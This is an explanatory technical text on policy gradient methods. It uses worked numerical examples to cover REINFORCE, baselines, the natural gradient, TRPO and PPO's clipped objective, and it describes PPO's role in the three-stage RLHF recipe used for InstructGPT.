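# Proximal Policy Optimisation and the basic policy gradient: stability, control of update size, and PPO's role in early RLHF

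## Learning from reward and from human preferences

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. One family of techniques, policy gradient methods, adjusts the parameters of a neural network to make actions with good outcomes more probable and actions with bad outcomes less probable. Ronald Williams published the oldest form of the basic policy gradient, REINFORCE, in 1992. The basic method makes one adjustment for each batch of experience and then needs a fresh batch. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017, makes several adjustments using the same batch. To keep those adjustments from going too far, it compares the changing network with the one that collected the data.

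PPO was first used for simulated robots and video games. It became much more widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of human preferences. People often claim that PPO is more stable than the basic policy gradient and that RLHF needed it. Both claims concern what happens when a system learns from data it produces itself.

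### States, actions and advantages

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the situation in which the system must act, in this case the room's temperature. The action is what the system does, which is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is +1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A thermostat could store its policy in a small table, but in the methods discussed here a neural network with parameters θ computes the probabilities, and learning means changing θ.

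To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose the room warms by 2°F in each step with the heater on and cools by 2°F with it off. The reward depends on the temperature after the action. An episode starts at 66°F and lasts two steps. The untrained policy turns the heater on or off with equal probability.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given point to the end of the episode. If the first toss turns the heater on, the room reaches 68° and the reward is 1. After the second toss, the room either reaches 70°, for another reward of 1, or falls back to 66°, for a reward of 0, so the average return after "on" is 1.5. If the first toss leaves the heater off, the room falls to 64° and cannot get back to a rewarded temperature before the episode ends, so the return is 0. The value of the starting state is the policy's average return from there, which is 0.75.

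The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in that state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, writes it as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V is the value of the state. For the thermostat at 66° the advantage of "on" is 1.5 − 0.75 = +0.75 and that of "off" is −0.75. These are the numbers that a policy gradient method uses to decide which probabilities to raise and by how much. They belong to the policy as well as to the action. Under a policy that always switched the heater on, the value of the starting state would be 2, and the advantage of "on" would be zero, since "on" would then be no better than usual.

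Advantages also account for delayed rewards. If the same thermostat starts at 64°, switching the heater on earns no immediate reward because 66° is still too cold, but it makes 68° reachable on the second step. The average return is 0.5 after "on" and 0 after "off", so "on" has an advantage of +0.25 even though both actions earn the same immediate reward. In long tasks, designers often multiply each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so that earlier rewards count more than later ones. RLHF usually uses γ = 1, which leaves rewards undiscounted.

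For a real task nobody can work out these averages by hand. The system has to estimate them from the episodes it has played, and single episodes are noisy: from 66°, an episode that begins with "on" returns 1 half the time and 2 the other half. Hence the critic, a second network that takes a state and predicts the return from there. With a critic one can estimate the advantage of a single action from a single step:

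A ≈ r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. A perfect critic for the coin-tossing thermostat predicts 0.75 at the start and 0.5 at 68° with one step to go. The estimate for "on" is then 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = +0.75, the right answer, whichever way the second toss falls. A critic that wrongly predicted 0 at 68° would make it +0.25. So the critic removes noise from the estimate and puts its own errors in. It also has to keep learning for as long as the policy does, because a value describes one particular policy and goes out of date when the policy changes. In PPO for language models the critic is another large language model, as Lambert points out, which makes it an expensive way of reducing noise.

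### Data that change with the policy

The thermostat learns from temperatures that its own actions brought about. A method is on-policy when it needs data from the very policy it is updating, and the basic policy gradient is on-policy in this strict sense. (PPO relaxes the requirement somewhat, and much of its machinery exists to make that safe.)

Supervised learning works from a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that each new predictor changes the loss but not the distribution of samples. It contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the reward function is fixed and each new policy changes the distribution of samples. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) adds that the samples are not independent of one another, and names these difficulties as direct causes of the inefficiency and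 instability of reinforcement learning algorithms.

This can make training unstable. If an image classifier takes a bad training step and starts calling every cat a dog, the labelled photographs are unchanged, and the next pass through them begins to correct the error. But suppose a bad update cuts the thermostat's probability of switching on at 66° from 0.5 to 0.01. Of every hundred episodes that start at 66°, about one now reaches 68°, down from about fifty. The other ninety-nine return zero and give no evidence that a better action exists, so the next update must work from worse data. A worse policy does not always produce less useful data, since one that tries odd actions may score badly and still collect more instructive episodes. But a bad policy that almost always chooses the same actions has little chance of discovering better ones.

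The initial damage can also look small. The lecture slide *Contrast with Supervised Learning* notes that a small local change in the policy can change the return enormously. If a task requires a hundred correct actions in a row, a policy that gets each one right with probability 0.999 succeeds about 90% of the time. Lowering that probability to 0.99 reduces the success rate to about 37%.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

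If large changes are dangerous, one needs a measure of size. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over every outcome x. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

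Let Q be the thermostat's coin toss, 0.5 for "on" and 0.5 for "off", and let P be the policy after an update, with 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37.

If the update had stopped at 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would have been only about 0.02. The actual change in probability was four times as large, but its KL divergence was about eighteen times as large. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two policies, and exchanging P and Q changes the first figure from 0.37 to 0.51. It is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, though people in the field often call it one.

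A policy has a separate distribution for every state, so a single divergence figure for the whole policy must be either an average over states or a sum along an episode. An average can make a large change look small. In the hundred-action task, the fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a divergence of about 0.014 per action, which is less than that of the seemingly harmless step from 0.5 to 0.6, but it adds up to about 1.4 over a hundred actions.

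### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. The model is therefore already a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended. This transition rule is known, so it doesn't have to be learned. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small shifts in them multiply, as they did in the hundred-action task.

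The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete, so a good score for a two-hundred-token answer does not show which tokens deserved the credit. Lambert describes many RLHF implementations as treating the entire answer as one action, with a single state (the prompt) and a single reward. Every token in the answer then receives the same advantage. A critic makes it possible to estimate a separate advantage for each token. For example, suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the critic predicts a final reward of 0.5 after the words "The capital of France is" and 0.9 once "Paris" follows. With no reward in between and γ = 1, the token "Paris" has an estimated advantage of +0.4. PPO's place in RLHF depends partly on whether these per-token estimates justify a second large network.

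RLHF differs from the thermostat in two more ways that affect stability. First, the thermostat begins with a random policy, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model that already writes fluent text, so it has less to discover but bad updates can damage abilities it already has. Second, part of the data in RLHF stays fixed, because the prompts come from a dataset and, in the standard setup, the model's answer to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A language model that has learned to write nonsense therefore still gets the same prompts, whereas a robot that has learned to fall over no longer sees the far end of the room. However, all the answers the language model can learn from are now nonsense.

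### The three stages of RLHF

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but no one can write down a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF instead learns the reward from people's judgements. The standard recipe is the one used for InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI published in 2022. OpenAI reused its methods for ChatGPT. Later recipes have added many more rounds and other kinds of reward, but the early arguments about PPO concern the InstructGPT recipe.

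The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses, most of them written by people, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. Lambert puts the number of examples at about 10,000. The model then answers questions, though not yet especially well.

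In the second stage people compare answers. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, to agree with those choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

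P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people will prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. That is a penalty of 0.31 if the labeller did pick the first answer and 1.31 if not. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

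The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A reward of 3 has no meaning alone, since it is good if the model's answers to that prompt usually score 1 but bad if they usually score 5. This is one reason advantages, which are also differences, suit RLHF better than raw rewards.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, for which InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts. The language model, now the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model, which is now fixed, scores them. The training program turns the scores into advantages and uses them to update the policy, which then answers the next batch of prompts. The scores only approximate human judgement, and they become less reliable as the policy moves towards kinds of text that no labeller compared. RLHF therefore also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting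 from a frozen copy of the starting model.

The first two stages are supervised learning on fixed data, and they are the same whichever policy gradient method is used in the third. The basic policy gradient and PPO can start the third stage from the same model, with the same prompts and reward model. They differ only after a batch of answers has been scored. The basic method takes one step and then samples new answers, while PPO takes further steps on the same answers.

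## The basic policy gradient and how one update can ruin a policy

The basic method updates the policy once per batch by moving the parameters θ in the direction that raises the average return fastest. That direction is the gradient, which lists the slope of the average return with respect to each parameter. Nobody can compute the gradient exactly for a real task, so the method estimates it from the batch.

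### Deriving the gradient

Take a single decision first, in which action a earns reward R(a). The policy's average reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a),

with the sum running over all actions. The parameters affect how often the policy chooses an action but not what the action earns, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) R(a).

A system that learns by trial and error can't use this formula as it stands, because it would need the reward of every action and it observes only the rewards of the actions it takes. A rule from calculus gets round this. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), and therefore ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a). Substituting gives

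∇J = Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) R(a) = E[ ∇ log π(a) · R(a) ],

where E is the average over actions drawn from the policy. This average is easy to estimate: draw some actions, multiply each ∇ log π(a) by the reward that followed, and take the mean. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average, though any one estimate may be far off.

A policy with one parameter and two actions makes this concrete. Let the probability of the good action be

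p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ),

which is 0.5 at θ = 0 and approaches 1 as θ grows. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived the resulting update: after each draw, θ changes by the learning rate α (a number that sets the length of the step) times the reward times one of those two slopes. At p = 0.5 with α = 1, a reward of 1 for the good action raises θ by 0.5.

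Longer tasks need one more observation. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so they vanish from the gradient, and a thermostat can learn without a model of how rooms warm up. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the gradient in a form that can use a critic. With advantages as the weights, it is

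∇J = E[ Σ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ],

with the sum over the steps of an episode. Sutton and colleagues draw attention to a missing term. Changing θ changes which states the policy visits, yet the formula contains no derivative of the visiting frequencies. That is convenient, but the formula gives only the slope at the current θ. A few steps away the states and their frequencies may be quite different.

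### What a baseline changes

The formula uses advantages where the derivation began with rewards. The replacement is legitimate because one may subtract any number b(s) from the return, provided it doesn't depend on the action chosen. The subtracted part contributes

E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · b(s) ] = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always sum to 1, and the slope of a constant is zero. So a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone.

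Subtracting a baseline from the reward can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the good action earns a reward of 101, the bad one earns 100, and the policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Without a baseline, a draw of the good action gives an estimate of +50.5 and a draw of the bad action gives −50. The true gradient is the average of the two, 0.25. Averaging about 40,000 draws would bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient. With a baseline of 100.5, either action gives exactly +0.25, so a single draw is enough to obtain the true gradient.

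Without the baseline, both rewards are positive, so every update makes the sampled action more probable, even if it is the worse one. Williams compares this to a biased random walk. On average, θ moves towards the better action, but sampling the worse action several times in a row can move θ so far the other way that the policy settles on the worse action. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, every update moves θ towards the better action.

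Lower variance, the usual explanation of why baselines help, seems to be only part of the reason. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines that gave gradient estimates of identical variance and found that training still turned out differently. It attributes the difference to how quickly a policy commits to an action. With a low baseline, most outcomes count as better than expected, so the policy repeats what it has just done and may lock in a poor action, whereas a high baseline makes most outcomes count as worse than expected, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) develops this explanation by analysing how fast a policy would commit to an action if it drew that action forever. This part of its analysis assumes rewards without noise, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting how large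 networks behave. Still, it suggests that low variance alone does not prevent a policy from settling on a poor action.

### Three methods called "basic"

"Basic" or "vanilla" policy gradient can mean any of at least three methods. All take one gradient step per batch, but they weight the log-probabilities differently.

In its original form for episodes, REINFORCE weights every action by the return of the whole episode minus a baseline, so all actions in an episode share the credit or blame equally. Williams found this version especially slow.

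The per-step version weights each action only by the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. It also subtracts a learned baseline, which depends on the state, from the sum of those rewards. Brunskill (2026) presents this as the "vanilla" algorithm in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning. The algorithm collects episodes, subtracts the predicted return from the actual return at each step, refits the predictor, and updates the policy.

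Advantage actor-critic (A2C) also uses the critic's predictions in place of the rewards from the rest of an episode, so updates can begin before the episode ends. It runs several copies of the policy in parallel for a few steps before each update. Errors in the critic can now bias the gradient, whereas in the per-step version a poor baseline only adds noise.

The thermostat from the previous section shows the difference. It starts at 66°F, switches on and earns 1, then switches off and earns nothing. With a perfect critic and one-step estimates for A2C, the weights are:

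| Method | First action ("on") | Second action ("off") |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, whole return minus 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Per-step return minus learned baseline | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| A2C | +0.75 | −0.50 |
| True advantage | +0.75 | −0.50 |

REINFORCE makes the mistake on the second step more likely because the episode went better than average. The per-step version makes the mistake less likely, but it undervalues the first action because the later mistake lowered that action's return. Such errors cancel out only over many episodes, which is why Sutton and colleagues judged a learned value function essential for rapid learning.

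The loose use of "vanilla" matters in comparisons with PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses the word in its introduction for the family that includes A2C, but lists A2C and a vanilla policy gradient as separate competitors in its experiments.

### Parameters and behaviour

The basic method's gradient estimates are noisy, though better baselines and larger batches reduce the noise. Even with an exact gradient, the size of an update would be hard to control, because the learning rate sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient, and the same movement can change the policy's behaviour a little or a lot.

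In the two-action policy, a step of +2 from θ = 0 raises the probability of the good action from 0.50 to 0.88. The same step from θ = 5 raises it from 0.993 to 0.999. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is about 0.33 in the first case and 0.004 in the second, about eighty times smaller. *Natural Policy Gradients* (Fragkiadaki, 2020) uses this family of policies to illustrate that a good step size depends on where the policy is in parameter space.

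The effect of a learning rate also depends on the policy's parameterisation. Suppose we replace σ(θ) with σ(10φ), where φ = θ/10. Both formulas describe the same policies, but the gradient with respect to φ is ten times as large, and each unit of φ has ten times the effect of a unit of θ. With the same learning rate, an update to φ therefore changes the policy as much as a step in θ 100 times as long as the original. A neural network has many layers of such scaling, so it is hard to predict what a given learning rate will do to the policy.

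### One bad update

Now let the two-action policy be a good one, with p = 0.90, which corresponds to θ ≈ 2.20. The good action earns 1 and the bad action earns 0, so the true advantage of the bad action is −0.9. The policy draws the bad action once, and the estimated advantage comes out at +5. A freak reward could cause that, or a critic whose prediction was far too low. With a learning rate of 1, the change in θ is

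1 × (−0.90) × 5 = −4.5.

The new value is θ ≈ −2.30, and the probability of the good action falls from 0.90 to about 0.09. As the formula prescribes, the update made the bad action more likely because it had appeared excellent. The action's rarity made the step larger, since the slope for the bad action is −p and p was high.

The policy now has to recover using data it collects itself. It draws the good action about once in eleven attempts, and 39% of ten-draw batches contain no good action. With an accurate baseline, each good draw raises θ by about 0.83, but each bad draw raises it by only 0.008, because the baseline is now close to the reward for a bad action.

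Recovery would be slow even without unlucky sampling, because the exact gradient here is p(1 − p), which is small whenever the policy is nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. If every later update used the exact gradient with the same learning rate, it would still take about 28 updates to undo the damage of one. Had the error been twice as large, with a misleading advantage of +10, p would have dropped to about 0.001 and recovery would have taken around 930 updates, more than thirty times as many.

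Fragkiadaki describes such a collapse as permanent. In the two-action example, the policy is certain to recover if the gradients are exact, but recovery is much less certain with a finite number of samples.

### Why one batch allows only one step

When data are expensive, it is tempting to take several steps on the same batch. In most implementations the program computes the gradient by differentiating the objective

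L(θ) = average of log π(a|s) · A,

over the batch, and nothing in the software prevents a programmer from taking another step on it. Schulman and colleagues call this "not well-justified" and report that it often leads to destructively large updates.

The justification fails after the first step because E in the derivation is an average over actions drawn from the current policy. The actions in the batch still occur with the old policy's frequencies, while ∇ log π comes from the new policy. The advantages are also out of date, since they compare each action with the old policy's average. The gradient of L matches the policy gradient at the parameters that produced the data, but generally not at other parameters.

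L also has no sensible maximum for further steps to approach. Suppose that at p = 0.90 the policy draws the good action once, and noise gives it an advantage of −1. The objective for this single sample is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. With a learning rate of 1, the first step lowers p only slightly, to 0.89. Each further step on the same sample changes θ more than the last, because the slope 1 − p grows as p falls. After ten steps p is 0.60, and after twenty it is below 0.001. Drawing a fresh sample after each step would soon have provided evidence that the action was good.

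A positive advantage is less dangerous, since the slope shrinks as the action becomes more probable. But repeated steps still push the action's probability towards 1 based on a single observation. An algorithm that uses a batch more than once must at least correct for the change in the policy's probabilities, which PPO does with its probability ratio.

### Smaller and adaptive steps

In defence of the basic method, the examples use a recklessly high learning rate. With a rate of 0.05, the misleading advantage of +5 would have lowered p from 0.90 only to 0.88. Averaging over a batch of a hundred draws would also have reduced that sample's effect to a hundredth, even at a rate of 1. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of the method with a suitable critic converges to a local optimum if the step sizes shrink towards zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

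A small learning rate requires more samples. With exact gradients, the two-action policy needs about 13 updates to go from p = 0.50 to 0.90 at a learning rate of 1, and about 265 at a rate of 0.05. Each update uses a fresh batch, so a robot would have to make, or a language model write, twenty times as many attempts or answers. A fixed rate must also be small enough for the most sensitive policy met during training, which makes it smaller than necessary for the others.

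Adaptive optimisers, which rescale the step for each parameter using recent gradients, remove some of this waste but still need tuning. In *Where Did My Optimum Go?*, Henderson, Romoff and Pineau (2018) tested ten optimisers on simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds for every setting. Adam and RMSProp, two popular adaptive optimisers, worked well in a narrow range of low learning rates and diverged as the rate approached 0.01. Plain gradient steps with momentum tolerated a wider range of rates, but for A2C the adaptive optimisers reached better results when well tuned. The range was narrow for PPO as well as A2C, so the learning rate still matters even though PPO limits the update itself.

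Adam still rescales updates using gradients with respect to the parameters, without accounting for how much the policy's probabilities change. In their experiments, Schulman and colleagues included a vanilla policy gradient that measured the KL divergence between the old and new policies after each batch and adjusted Adam's step size accordingly. This is a stronger baseline for PPO than a policy gradient with a fixed step size, but the adjustment affects only the next update and does not undo one that was too large.

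### The natural gradient

The first remedy to build a measure of behaviour into the update itself was the natural gradient, which Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, brought to reinforcement learning. The ordinary gradient is the direction of fastest improvement for a given distance in parameters. The natural gradient is the direction of fastest improvement for a given small change in the policy's probabilities. It comes from multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix F, the Fisher information matrix:

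natural gradient = F⁻¹ ∇J, where F = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s)ᵀ ].

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the policy is to changes in each combination of parameters. For a small step Δθ, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. Multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹ therefore shortens the step in directions that change the policy a lot and lengthens it in directions that change it little.

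In the two-action example, F is the single number p(1 − p). The exact gradient is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1 everywhere, and the flat region no longer slows the damaged policy's recovery. With exact natural gradients and a learning rate of 1, the policy recovers from the first accident in five updates instead of 28, and from the second in nine instead of about 930.

Kakade showed the same effect in a task with two states, where staying in the first gives a reward of 1 per step and staying in the second gives 2. The policy initially spends 80% of its time in the first state. The ordinary gradient weights learning by how often the policy visits each state, so it raises the probability of staying in the first state faster than that of staying in the second. Visits to the second state become rarer, which slows learning there further. The share of time spent in the second state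 fell from 20% to about one in ten million before the policy reached the optimum. The natural gradient reached the optimum about ten million times sooner. Kakade computed both gradients exactly, so noise did not cause the difference. In Tetris, where he had to work from simulated games, the ordinary gradient did poorly and the natural gradient improved the policy dramatically. On a board of half the height, the ordinary gradient eventually reached the same score, so its problem in that case was speed.

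The direction alone does not prevent harmful updates. If the policy at p = 0.90 again draws the bad action with an advantage of +5, dividing by F = 0.09 increases the harmful change in θ from −4.5 to −50. To prevent this, the length of the step also has to be set by its effect on behaviour. Fragkiadaki derives the step size from a limit on the KL divergence. With a limit of 0.02, the same misleading sample moves θ by about −0.67, and p falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. The update is still in the wrong direction, but the policy still chooses the good action most of the time, and the next batch can correct the error.

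The matrix F is hard to use with large networks because it has one row and one column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, F would have a trillion entries, and the algorithm would have to invert it again whenever the policy changed. Later trust region methods approximated this calculation, and PPO replaced it with a comparison of the old and new probabilities of the sampled actions.

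## How PPO limits change by comparison with the old policy

To reuse a batch, PPO has to evaluate a changed policy using data from the old one. An exact formula relates one policy's performance to another policy's advantages. PPO and the trust region method that preceded it use an approximation of this formula.

### The performance-difference identity

The formula comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For any two policies,

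J(new) = J(old) + E_new[ Σ γᵗ A_old(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where J is the average return, E_new is the average over episodes that the new policy plays, and A_old is the advantage measured against the old policy.

To prove this, we can write each advantage as r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the old policy's value. When we add these terms along an episode, the γV(s′) from each step cancels the −V(s) from the next. This leaves the sum of the rewards, which averages J(new), minus the value of the starting state, which averages J(old).

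We can check the formula on the two-step thermostat that starts at 66°F. The old policy tosses a coin and has an average return of 0.75. The new policy always switches the heater on. Its first action has an advantage of +0.75. It then reaches 68°F with one step to go, where "on" has an advantage of +0.5. The formula gives 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2, which matches the new policy's actual return.

The identity implies that a new policy is at least as good as the old one if its actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state. In practice, estimation errors make it hard to avoid a negative average in some states. The update's overall effect then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which data from the old policy do not show.

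### The surrogate objective

Two things separate the old data from the average in the identity: the old policy chose different actions, and it visited different states. The actions are easy to correct. Define the probability ratio

ρ = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

the probability that the current policy gives an action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Weighting each sample by its ratio turns an average over the old policy's actions into an average over the new policy's:

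Σ π_old(a|s) · ρ · A = Σ π_θ(a|s) · A.

In the two-action example, suppose an update lowers the probability of the good action from 0.90 to 0.80. The ratio is then about 0.89 for the good action and 2 for the bad one. Of 100 actions sampled from the old policy, about 90 were good and 10 were bad. Weighted by their ratios, they count as about 80 and 20.

The states are much harder to correct, and the usual choice is to leave them alone. The result is the surrogate objective,

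L(θ) = E_old[ ρA ],

in which the actions have the new policy's frequencies and the states still have the old policy's.

At the old policy, the gradient of the surrogate L is the policy gradient. The gradient of the ratio is ∇ρ = ∇π_θ / π_old = ρ ∇ log π_θ, and every ρ equals 1 there, so the gradient of L is the average of ∇ log π_θ · A. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises the true return.

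The surrogate can be badly wrong after a larger update. For example, suppose a lamp is off at the start, and in each of two steps the policy presses the switch with probability q, whether the lamp is on or off. The policy earns 1 if the lamp is on at the end. This requires exactly one press, so the average return is 2q(1 − q). The return is 0.32 for an old policy with q = 0.2, and the highest possible return is 0.5, at q = 0.5.

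With exact advantages from the old policy, the surrogate estimate of the return is 0.32 + 1.2(q − 0.2), the tangent to the true curve at q = 0.2. At q = 1 the estimate is 1.28, which is more than any policy can earn, while the true return is 0. The estimate is wrong because it uses the states visited by the old policy. Under that policy, the lamp was off before the second step 80% of the time, so another press usually helped. If the policy always presses, the lamp is already on before the second step, and the second press switches it off.

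As a remedy, Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration, which finds a policy that favours actions with large advantages and mixes a small share of it into the old policy. They proved that the gain grows in proportion to the share while the possible error grows with the square of the share, so a small enough share guarantees an improvement. But the mixture is awkward to represent with a neural network, because every update adds another network to it.

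### Trust region policy optimisation

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to policies of any form. Let L be the surrogate added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. Their bound is

J(new) ≥ J(old) + L(new) − C · KL_max, with C = 4mγ / (1 − γ)²,

where m is the largest advantage in absolute value and KL_max is the KL divergence between the two policies in the state where they differ most.

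One of their two proofs explains why the error is small near the old policy. In this proof, both policies run with the same random numbers, so they usually choose the same action and differ with probability at most d in any state. They visit identical states until they first choose different actions. The surrogate correctly counts the advantage of the first different action and is wrong only if the policies differ again later. The probability that they differ twice is of order d². The same quadratic pattern appears with the lamp, where the surrogate overestimates the lamp's return by exactly 2(q − 0.2)².

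At the old policy, L and the divergence are both zero, so the right-hand side of the bound equals J(old). Any policy that makes the right-hand side higher must therefore have a higher true return than the old policy. An algorithm that maximised this expression after every batch would never make the policy worse, provided the advantages were exact.

The bound guarantees improvement only for very small updates. With γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600m, so a divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396m. The surrogate gain over a whole episode cannot exceed 100m, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement for an update of this size, even though such updates often work well.

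Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) therefore drops the penalty and solves a different problem:

maximise E_old[ ρA ] subject to average KL(old ‖ new) ≤ δ.

Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. They also replaced the largest divergence over states with the average, because a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. The practical algorithm therefore lacks the original guarantee. On a simple pole-balancing task, where they could compute the maximum, the stricter constraint gave similar results but slightly slower learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave some theoretical support for using the average by deriving a limit on how much worse one update can make the policy. The limit depends on δ and does not guarantee an improvement.

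To solve the constrained problem, TRPO computes the natural gradient, v = F⁻¹g, from the surrogate's gradient g without ever writing out the Fisher matrix F. A procedure called conjugate gradient finds v approximately using only products of F with a vector. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the initial length of the step as

√( 2δ / vᵀFv ),

which would make the KL divergence exactly δ if it were a quadratic function of the parameters. Since it is only approximately quadratic, TRPO then checks the real divergence and the real surrogate, and shortens the step until the divergence is within the limit and the surrogate has improved. Without this check, Schulman and colleagues found, the algorithm occasionally took a step that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

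The constraint made a practical difference on simulated hopping and walking robots. TRPO learned both gaits, while a natural gradient with a fixed step-size coefficient never learned to move forward, even after the researchers tried a range of coefficients and kept the best. The robot results are averages of five runs per method. The networks were small by later standards, with at most about 8,000 parameters for the robots and 33,500 for Atari games.

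TRPO needs extra computation because it is a second-order method, which uses curvature as well as slope. Each product with F takes about as long to compute as an ordinary gradient, so ten products per update would take over 90% of the computing time. Schulman and colleagues avoided most of this extra time by computing the products on a tenth of the data. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still call TRPO highly inefficient in *Simple Policy Optimization*, but the 2015 figures suggest that computing time was not the main obstacle.

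The PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues places more emphasis on TRPO's complexity and limited compatibility. TRPO did not work with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, or with a single network that serves as both policy and critic. Its KL limit applies to changes in action probabilities, so it does not determine how far to move parameters that affect only the critic. Ordinary gradient steps with an optimiser such as Adam work in both cases, so PPO uses them and restrains policy changes through the objective rather than the optimiser.

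### The clipped objective

PPO's main objective is

L_CLIP(θ) = E_old[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ].

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged inside the range and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The objective behaves as follows for samples with advantages of +2 and −2.

| Advantage | ρ | ρA | Clipped ratio × A | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
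|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.5 (below) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the action's probability |
| +2 | 1.1 (inside) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises the action's probability |
| +2 | 1.5 (above) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| −2 | 0.5 (below) | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.1 (inside) | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | Lowers the action's probability |
| −2 | 1.5 (above) | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the action's probability |

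The gradient of the clipped surrogate is zero when the action's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. Otherwise it is ρA ∇ log π, the same as for the unclipped surrogate.

The minimum matters in the first and last rows. Suppose an action had a positive advantage, but updates driven by other samples have halved its probability. With clipping alone, the objective would be flat there, and the sample could no longer help to reverse the change. The minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still raises the action's probability. Likewise, if an action with a negative advantage has become more probable, the gradient still lowers its probability.

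Clipping also makes the surrogate a more conservative estimate of the return in the lamp example. The table below gives the true return for several values of q, along with the two objectives' estimates, calculated using exact advantages from the old policy at q = 0.2.

| q | True return | Unclipped surrogate | Clipped, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
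| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.25 |

The unclipped surrogate is highest at q = 1, the policy that always fails, while the clipped objective is highest at q = 0.36, where the true return has risen from 0.32 to 0.46. A new batch collected with the q = 0.36 policy can guide the next update.

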